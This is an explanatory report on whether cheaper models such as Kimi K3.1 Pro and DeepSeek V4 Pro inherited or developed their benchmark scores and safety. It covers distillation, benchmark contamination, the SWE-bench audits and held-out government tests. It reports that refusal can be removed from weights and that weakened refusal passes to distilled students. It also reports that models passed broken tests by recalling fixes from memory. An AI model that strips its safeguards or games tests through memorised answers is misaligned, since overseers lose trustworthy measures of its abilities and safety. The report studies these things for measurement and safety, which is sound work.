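# Whether cheaper AI models that match frontier benchmarks have inherited or developed their capabilities and safety

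## What it means to inherit or develop a capability

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers charge for access to these models by the million tokens and compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a standard scoring method. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. Some models score close to a frontier model on public benchmarks at a fraction of its price, and people disagree about what such scores show.

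Kimi K3.1 Pro is a recent example. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on 23 October 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 from the American laboratory Anthropic. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), a composite of benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index, with 60% of its weight on private test sets or held-out answers. K3.1 Pro's score fell to 46, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and Astra rose to 57.

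K3.1 Pro's result on the private tests may mean that it was fitted to the public ones, but the new version also changed the tasks. It dropped GDPval-AA, a test of agents on which K3.1 Pro had come third, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It also added a set of scientific research tasks, on which K3.1 Pro scored 34% and Astra 63%. A weak science score doesn't show that a model's other scores came from fitting to the tests. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version, while the best open-weight models already available for download that day scored 32. K3.1 Pro is also open-weight, a term for models whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a separate index that Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over time, and put K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best proprietary models on 3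 December.

Arguments about cheaper models that match frontier benchmarks tend to conflate three questions: where a model's ability came from, whether that ability is general or limited to tasks resembling those in training, and whether the model also acquired the safety behaviour of the stronger models.

In this report, a model has inherited an ability if it learned it by training on another model's outputs. It has developed an ability if the ability came from the developer's own data, training and safety work. These terms describe how a model got an ability, not whether the ability is real. The table gives a hypothetical example of each combination.

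| | General: holds on new tasks of the same kind | Narrow: matches patterns seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | A small model trains on a larger model's worked solutions, then solves problems that neither has seen | A model picks up a stronger model's tone and confidence while its facts stay wrong |
| Developed | A laboratory rewards its model for fixing bugs in many kinds of software, and the skill carries over to unfamiliar programs | A laboratory writes training exercises modelled on a public benchmark, and only that score goes up |

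A model can copy another model's style without its accuracy. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* cites this as a known problem, from Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 study of imitation models. But copying doesn't have to end that way. K3.1 Pro scored 45% on a private set of 40 hard physics questions, on which the best model scored 72%. However K3.1 Pro was trained, memorized answers are a poor explanation for that score. Training a model independently doesn't guarantee real capability either, since a developer can overfit to a test without using a competitor's model.

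### How a model gets its abilities

Developers start with an untrained network and train it to predict each next token in an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight family, reports using 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models. A base model contains most of the finished product's knowledge of the world, but it only continues text and has not been trained to answer questions or refuse harmful ones.

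All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers, which the model learns to reproduce token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task itself and gets a reward for good attempts, such as code that passes its tests. Safety training uses the same methods to make the model refuse dangerous requests.

Post-training can raise benchmark scores a lot. K3.1 Pro has the same architecture as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Moonshot's product site, Kimi, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more computing power spent on post-training. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3 scored 13% and K3.1 Pro 65.7%, according to kv.by. Artificial Analysis got 67% for K3.1 Pro in its own run, the highest score of any model it measured.

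### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning traces (the step-by-step working before the final answer) if they are visible. The developer then discards the failed or garbled answers and trains the student on the rest with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

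Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the teacher's answer, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the student assigns. The next-token loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss adds up a penalty for each token in the teacher's answer, and the penalty grows as the probability the student assigned to that token shrinks. A token to which the student assigned 90% adds about 0.1, while one to which it assigned 1% adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total.

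This needs nothing except the teacher's text. A developer who can also see the probabilities inside the teacher has more to work with, because at every position the teacher has a view on all possible next tokens and the text records only the one it picked. The student can then train to match the whole spread, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

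$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{teacher}}(v) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, given the text so far, and the training loss adds up these sums over all positions. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Thinking Machines note that the two methods have the same objective, since sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities. So a company that can see only a rival's text can still train toward that objective, but it needs more text than it would if it could see the probabilities.

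Both methods train the student model only on text that the teacher model generated, which rarely contains the mistakes a weaker model makes. When the student later works through a long problem on its own and makes an early mistake, it has to continue from a situation its training never covered, and the errors accumulate.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write and the teacher mark. The student attempts the problem. The teacher then reads the attempt and computes, for each token, how likely it would have been to write the same thing at that point. The loss is the KL divergence with the two models swapped round, averaged over the student's own text:

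$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Swapping the teacher and student in the KL divergence changes how heavily the student is penalised. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "so" 60% of the time and "but" 40%, while the student says "so" 99% of the time and "but" 1%. The forward divergence is about 1.18, which is high because the student has nearly lost a word the teacher often uses. The reverse divergence is only 0.46, because the student mostly says something the teacher would also say. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a set of slides by PKU ML Agent Group, explains that forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might say, while reverse KL pushes it towards what the teacher says most.

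Thinking Machines illustrate the marking with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the correct answer is zero because they melt. A small student model treated the question as arithmetic. The larger teacher model most heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of thought. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding tokens. Reinforcement learning would have given the student only the information that its answer was wrong.

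That extra detail makes training much cheaper. Thinking Machines quotes results from Alibaba's Qwen team, in which reinforcement learning raised a student model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation raised the same student's score to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. The competition problems are public, so the gain does not by itself establish general ability.

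A developer can train a student model on a teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote only if it can obtain those probabilities. This is easy with its own models or open-weight models, and usually impossible with a rival's closed model. The developer can still use a closed model to grade whole answers as right or wrong during reinforcement learning. The resulting capabilities are harder to classify as inherited or developed, because the student writes every answer itself but another company's model determines which answers are rewarded.

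Laboratories also distil from their own models. To make DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists from one base model for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then merged them into a single model by on-policy distillation, so DeepSeek-V4 inherited abilities that DeepSeek had developed. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds the same pattern at several other developers and notes that the teachers are usually no bigger than the student. A mention of distillation in a technical report is therefore very weak evidence that the developer copied from competitors.

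### Kinds of cheaper model, and why they are cheap

One kind of cheaper model is a smaller version that a laboratory makes of its own large model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this practice routine among frontier laboratories, and Google's report on its small Gemma 3 models describes training them with a larger in-house teacher model. In these cases the inheritance is open and authorised, and the company that did the original safety work also controls the smaller model.

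A competitor's model, such as K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek-V4, comes from a separate base model and post-training programme. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's account of what went into each.

A model fine-tuned from another developer's open weights can inherit capabilities from several sources. To make the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, DeepSeek fine-tuned compact versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on reasoning traces from its own R1. Their general knowledge came from Alibaba's or Meta's pre-training, and their reasoning style came from DeepSeek.

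A low price does not point to any one of these, because it can have ordinary causes. Many current models are sparse, meaning they use only a small part of the network for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, about 3%, and K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of 2.8 trillion. Better algorithms also reduce computation. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2. Smaller models are cheaper still. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the Flash version, with 13 billion active parameters, comes close to the larger one on reasoning when given more time to think, but knows less and falls behind on the hardest agent tasks.

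Price also depends on the seller's margin. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Google sold Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 per million tokens until the end of November 2026, and the price of the same model was scheduled to double the next day. Moonshot cut its token prices by a third between K3 and K3.1 Pro without changing the architecture, but the newer model writes more, and the cost of completing one task on the index hardly changed ($1.98 against $2.00).

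Frontier laboratories can also make cheap models that perform nearly as well as more expensive ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has the same token prices as K3.1 Pro, and on the newer, mostly private index it came within 4 points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task.

### Safety inside and outside the weights

Safety training changes a model's weights, so any copy of the weights keeps its effects, and anyone who can edit the weights can undo them. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work which found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity, which a person with access can subtract.

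System-level safeguards are protections around the model, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, account checks, and monitoring for misuse. For example, TecAdmin describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, but says Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open only to organisations that pass a verification programme. Mythos customers can therefore get some answers on these subjects that Fable customers cannot.

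A student model cannot inherit a classifier or an account check from its teacher's text. It could learn refusals if the training text contains them, but a developer collecting useful answers has good reason to filter them out. Text that looks harmless can also pass on a teacher's weakened refusal. König and colleagues weakened refusal in two small teachers, trained students from the same model families only on answers to benign prompts, and found part of the weakness in the students.

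Developers can also change a model's weights by leaving material out of its training data. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data for the downloadable version of K3.1 Pro. In Moonshot's own test on recently discovered software vulnerabilities, the share of tasks solved fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, still far above the 33.3% solved by the earlier K3. The downloadable model also differs from the version trained with that material, so a test of one does not fully cover the other.

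### Three readings

Anthropic is the most prominent proponent of the view that cheaper rivals mostly inherit their capabilities. It accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of covertly distilling Claude, and attributes their progress "in significant part" to what they extracted. Inc. Russia reported that the White House made a similar accusation against Moonshot in July 2026. Anthropic also expects models built this way to lack safeguards, though its announcement reports no tests of this. These claims help Anthropic compete with these companies and campaign for export controls on chips.

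Moonshot and DeepSeek present their scores as the result of their own work. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's gains to reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains and the engineering that made it possible. Moonshot, too, has a product to sell. Even if its account is entirely accurate, it doesn't answer the accusation, because it takes K3 as its starting point and the dispute is about what went into K3 and earlier models.

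Others act as though a model's origin matters little and only its behaviour is worth testing. Artificial Analysis ranks models by results, regardless of origin. Coinbase's chief executive says the American cryptocurrency exchange halved its AI spending by moving to Kimi and GLM, another Chinese model family. Judging models by behaviour is sensible for a buyer with a well-defined task, who can test them on that task directly. It works less well for safety, where the worrying behaviour may be rare and no set of test prompts covers everything. König and colleagues argue for auditing how distilled models behave, because inspecting the training data misses too much. They direct this advice especially at developers whose student and teacher models share a base model, so a tester has to know which model was the teacher to follow it.

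## Audits of public benchmarks: why a score can exceed the ability

Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, and often the answers, from the internet, where developers also gather training text. Developers run many of the tests themselves and decide which results to announce. All of this can push a model's score above its real ability, whether the model is cheap or expensive. A cheaper model could therefore seem to match a frontier model because its score is more inflated, or because the same inflation in both scores makes a real gap look smaller.

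### Leaked questions

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Suppose a share $c$ of the questions leaked, the model always solves those, and it solves a share $p$ of the others, which is its true ability. Its score is

$$s = c + (1-c)p$$

If 30% of the questions leaked and a model answers all of those correctly, a model that can really solve 60% of the benchmark scores $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72$, or 72%. The inflation is $c(1-p)$, where $c$ is the share of questions leaked and $p$ is the model's true ability, so weaker models gain more from the same leak. A model with a true ability of 90% would rise only to 93%. Equal contamination therefore shrinks the measured gap between these two models from 30 points to 21.

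Models often fail on questions they have trained on, so the formula tends to overstate the effect of verbatim leaks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. (The Olmo team has since fixed the error.) If the model always solved leaked puzzles, it would have scored at least 49.5%, but it scored about 37%.

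*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a more extreme test, which mixed three full copies of six benchmarks into the fine-tuning data of a small Qwen model. The model then averaged 53.3% on the six, about 11 points above the 42.5% it averaged after training on 15,000 clean examples. When trained on 1.2 million clean examples instead, it averaged 61.2%, about 19 points above the same baseline.

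### Rewritten school mathematics problems

One way to measure contamination without seeing the training data is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. Two teams did this in 2024 with GSM8K, a public set of grade-school math word problems.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private. The problems were designed to match the difficulty of the public benchmark GSM8K. When shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones, so harder questions can't explain a model's lower score on GSM1k.

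Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. It fell at almost every model size in the Phi and Mistral families, but hardly at all for the frontier models of the time. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, though the relationship was loose.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data for only its largest model. They lean towards thinking that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. Even the contaminated models could do a fair amount of arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems.

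*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original wording was above the centre of the scores on the rewritten versions, which is what contamination would produce. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o. Scores also varied a lot between sets of rewritten questions that needed the same reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. A lead of a few points on 100 questions may therefore depend on which numbers the questions contain.

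Mirzadeh and colleagues also added an irrelevant clause to each problem, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. That drop shows a weakness in reasoning, which need not involve contamination. A drop on rewritten questions can reflect both problems, unless the testers check that the new questions are as hard as the originals, as carefully as the GSM1k team did. The models in these tests are now old, and grade-school arithmetic no longer separates the strongest models.

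### Near-copies and data shaped like the test

Most developers try to filter benchmark questions out of their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a typical method, which searches documents for runs of eight tokens that also appear in a benchmark question. The developers removed 197,149 matches from 88,625 documents. Most of the matches were nearly exact copies, and the developers acknowledge that the filter can't find paraphrased or translated questions. They scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results they report. An outsider who tests the models on one of the other 190 may get a more contaminated score than the reported ones.

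Such filters miss most "semantic duplicates", which are training examples that share the logic of a test question but express it in different words. For example, a function that flattens a nested list is a duplicate of a test question asking for one, even if no line of code matches. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for these duplicates in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

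Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and equally on the half it had not trained on. On True Detective, a related benchmark, it stayed at about 28%. They call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model improved on the whole benchmark but not at the kind of reasoning the benchmark is meant to measure. The formula above leaves this out because it uses the model's score on unleaked questions as its true ability.

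The same thing happened at a more realistic rate of duplication. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question, and they added MuSR duplicates to ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate. On questions with no duplicates, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap came from the clean version getting worse during training.

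The evidence that these gains were real is stronger than the evidence that they were shallow. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on True Detective before and after training, but the test might be too hard to show a modest improvement. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised the model's score on HumanEval, a separate Python benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so the exercises seem to have taught it some Python.

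Useful practice is often hard to distinguish from training to the test. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training a mid-sized open model on software repositories, including bug reports paired with the code changes that fixed them. SWE-bench, the best-known family of coding benchmarks, builds its tasks from the same kind of pair. In a controlled comparison, the extra training raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 48.4% to 61.8% with one agent program. It also raised the score on DeepSWE, a test of longer software jobs, from 6.4% to 10.4%. A company that wants its model to fix bugs has good reason to train it on bug fixes, and the DeepSWE result suggests that some of the skill was general.

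### Contamination through a teacher

A developer can filter its own data perfectly and still end up with a contaminated model if the teacher model that generated the data was trained on the test. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes how a frontier model can memorize a document that contains a benchmark problem, then reproduce some of it in the exercises it writes for the student model. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues more generally that distilled samples may still lead towards an answer after a filter has removed the question.

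In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated teacher models by fine-tuning small Qwen and Gemma models on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The teachers then answered 3,000 unrelated general questions, and the researchers trained student models on those answers. The students' GPQA scores rose by 4.8 points on average, and by 3.2 points even when the students saw only sequences of numbers that the teachers had generated.

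These GPQA results are less reliable than they look. The version used has 198 four-option questions, and the students started between 24% and 29%, near the 25% expected from guessing. For one student, the researchers also distilled from a clean teacher as a control. With number sequences, the contaminated teacher's student beat the clean teacher's by 1.5 points, or three questions. With ordinary text, the difference was ten questions. Most of the experiments had only one training run.

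The result was clearer on a second benchmark, ARC-Challenge, which has more than a thousand test questions. A student model scored 57.3% when its teacher had trained on ARC and 49.2% when its teacher had not. But the ARC-trained teacher had seen the official practice questions, not the test itself, so its student had picked up skill at this type of question, which Mansurov and colleagues distinguish from leakage. Every student also came from the same model family as its teacher. A company that trains on a rival's outputs usually has a different base model, and the effect may be smaller in that case, particularly with the number sequences.

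Other checks have found little contamination of this kind. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports on models that rewrote web pages into training text. In the worst case, 0.057% of the rewritten documents shared a run of ten words or tokens with a benchmark question. But this kind of check can't detect paraphrases, which models will produce when they rewrite text.

The quantum field theory project used a better test. After reinforcement learning on synthetic problems, its student model gained 5.6 and 5.9 points on two problem sets adapted from public sources, which the teacher might have memorized. It gained 5.7 points on TPBench, a private set written by people. If the gains had come from memorized problems, the gain on TPBench should have been smaller.

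### The SWE-bench audits

Contamination matters most on the benchmarks that developers use to sell their models, and in 2025 the main one for coding was SWE-bench Verified. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether the model's change works. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI, which had put the benchmark together in 2024, looked into the remaining failures.

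OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that weren't in the bug report. For example, one set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the report.

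These faults lower scores. They affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that correctly fixed every bug as described might score only about 84%. They also hide differences between the strongest models, because greater skill doesn't help on a task whose tests reject correct answers.

Memory helps on those tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the bug report left out, and correctly dated it to version 4.1 of Django, a web framework. A well-read programmer might know that too. OpenAI found stronger evidence of memorization when it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce fixes or task descriptions from memory. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the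 bug report and the fix.

So the frontier models that cheaper rivals are measured against were contaminated too. OpenAI didn't publish a contamination rate for each model or test any open-weight ones, so its audit can't show whether memorisation accounts for more of cheaper competitors' scores. OpenAI also competes with the companies whose scores it questioned, but the research organisation Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion and now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

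OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and had shown fewer and milder signs of contamination in OpenAI's checks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI's investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

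Some of these tasks had strict tests or vague instructions, which lower scores. Others had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, which raises scores. Thin tests were the problem the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Thin tests can explain about nine of those 14 percentage points. To pass the tasks that make up the other five, the model must have guessed, inferred or remembered something that the instructions left out or got wrong, unless the engineers mistakenly called some tasks broken.

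Three months later, NVIDIA was still using SWE-bench Pro to show that Nemotron 3.5 Super beats Nemotron 3 Ultra. Super has about a fifth of Ultra's active parameters and was trained with Ultra's base version as its teacher. Super may well be better, but SWE-bench Pro is poor evidence of that because roughly 30% of its tasks are broken.

### Choosing what to publish

A developer can also get an inflated score by testing several models and announcing the best result. Suppose it tests ten equally able variants whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The expected maximum of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant should score about 2.3 points above the average. With 27 variants, the expected gap is about 3 points.

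Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and it turns the votes into a rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies tested many variants there and published only the ones they chose. It reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

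How much this helps is disputed. Singh and colleagues' paper gives the gain in their simulation as about 100 rating points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators object that the simulation's result depends on a spread the researchers picked arbitrarily. They estimate the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, makes the same objection.

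Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real LMArena site. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replies that the difference is noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but a developer can exploit noise by testing many variants and picking the best. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of ten identical copies should score about 16 points above the model's true rating. LMArena's figure of an 11-point gain from 50 tests implies a standard deviation of about 5, which fits ratings based on more votes. Most of the disagreement about luck is therefore about how many votes a variant has when the developer chooses. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 16-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, so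 the effect matters much more for a model's rank than for its measured quality.

LMArena points out that this bias fades as new votes come in. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived. Fresh votes correct for a lucky score, but not for a developer picking or training the variant that best suits the site's voters. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture with 70% arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built to resemble the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data did little for other tasks. LMArena answers that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result is not direct evidence of how people would vote. It still shows that a large gain on one test may not carry over to other tasks.

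Choosing which benchmarks to report has a similar effect. Suppose two models are equally capable, but the gap between their scores varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the developer of one runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the 10 most favourable, its model will appear about 3 points ahead, even though every published number is correct. An outside tester can prevent this by fixing the list in advance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has compared self-reported scores with independent ones.

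### Prompts, tools and token budgets

The same model can get different scores depending on how the tester runs it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports 62.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when the model is run in the ordinary way, and 71.9% when several copies work in parallel and the model checks its own attempts. The same technique raised its DeepSWE score from 24.6% to 34.5%. The higher scores reflect real abilities of the larger system, but that system costs more to run, so listing them with the price of a single attempt makes the model look cheaper than it is.

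Small settings can also affect scores. Zhang and colleagues had to raise the limit on answer length from 256 to 1,000 tokens in their arithmetic tests because the default cut some models off before they reached an answer. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and in February 2026 it made large changes to its scaffold, the program that lets a model read files and run commands. Its scores are therefore not strictly comparable with those from other scaffolds, including its own earlier one. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, ran ten models through the original version of each test and a standardized one. The audit encountered incomplete instructions and released code that didn't match the documentation, so two careful testers could get different scores while believing they had run the same benchmark.

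Testers can check for this before they compare models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, did so in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by first reproducing OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own agent program. It also published the hardware and resource settings for its runs.

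## Independent tests on tasks the developers had not seen

A held-out benchmark keeps its tasks private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. The share of leaked questions $c$ in the contamination formula is then close to zero, and a model's score is close to its true ability at that kind of task. This makes a held-out test the most direct measure of general ability. An audit of a public benchmark can only estimate how much a leak helped, usually without access to the training data. However, outsiders can't check a private test for faulty questions the way engineers checked SWE-bench.

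### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, the US government's testing centre CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI had committed to the list of benchmarks in advance.

Two of the nine benchmarks were held out. One is PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself. The model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the new version passes. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. "Semi-private" means that a few third parties may have seen the tasks.

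CAISI used the same agent program and the same token budget for every model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) defines the weighted tokens in which the budget is counted. Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and everything it reads, including what it rereads at each step, counts at a further 2%. An agent that wrote 200,000 tokens, read 500,000 new ones and read 10 million in total, including rereading, would use 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000. That is just over the limit of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified and about half of the million allowed on PortBench. Equal budgets make the scores comparable, but they penalise a model that needs more tokens to finish a job, even if its tokens are cheap enough that a buyer would gladly pay for the extra ones.

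| Benchmark | Access | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
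| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | Held out | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro was within 7 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every public test except CTF-Archive-Diamond, but it was 33 to 34 points behind on the two held-out tests. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

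CAISI is part of the US government, and US companies compete with DeepSeek. DeepSeek can't rerun PortBench to look for mistakes, so a bug that happened to hurt one model would be hard for anyone outside CAISI to find. However, CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a badly configured model an unlikely explanation for the gap. The gap on PortBench is also almost the same size as the gap on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles CAISI didn't write.

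CAISI's presentation is more open to criticism than its choice of tests. It contrasts a chart of benchmarks that DeepSeek selected with a chart of benchmarks from CAISI's own list on which V4 Pro trails. The full table is more favorable to DeepSeek, with V4 Pro beating Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics tests.

The way testers access models can also bias a private benchmark over time. CAISI runs open-weight models on its own servers, so DeepSeek doesn't receive the questions. But CAISI has to send the questions to closed models through cloud services, so the developers of those models might be able to obtain them. Any such leak would favour the closed models in later tests.

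### Putting nine scores on one scale

To compare models across tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. The models are the students, and the benchmark tasks are the questions. CAISI uses the simplest version, in which model $i$ has one ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has one difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success is

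$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$, where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is $e^{\theta_1 - \theta_2}$, because the difficulty cancels out. The method can therefore compare two models that took partly different tests, if other models link the tests. CAISI fitted 35 models on 16 benchmarks this way.

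CAISI then converts ability to points, with 200 points for every tripling of the odds. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1260, and the difference of 460 multiplies the odds by

$$3^{460/200} \approx 12.5$$

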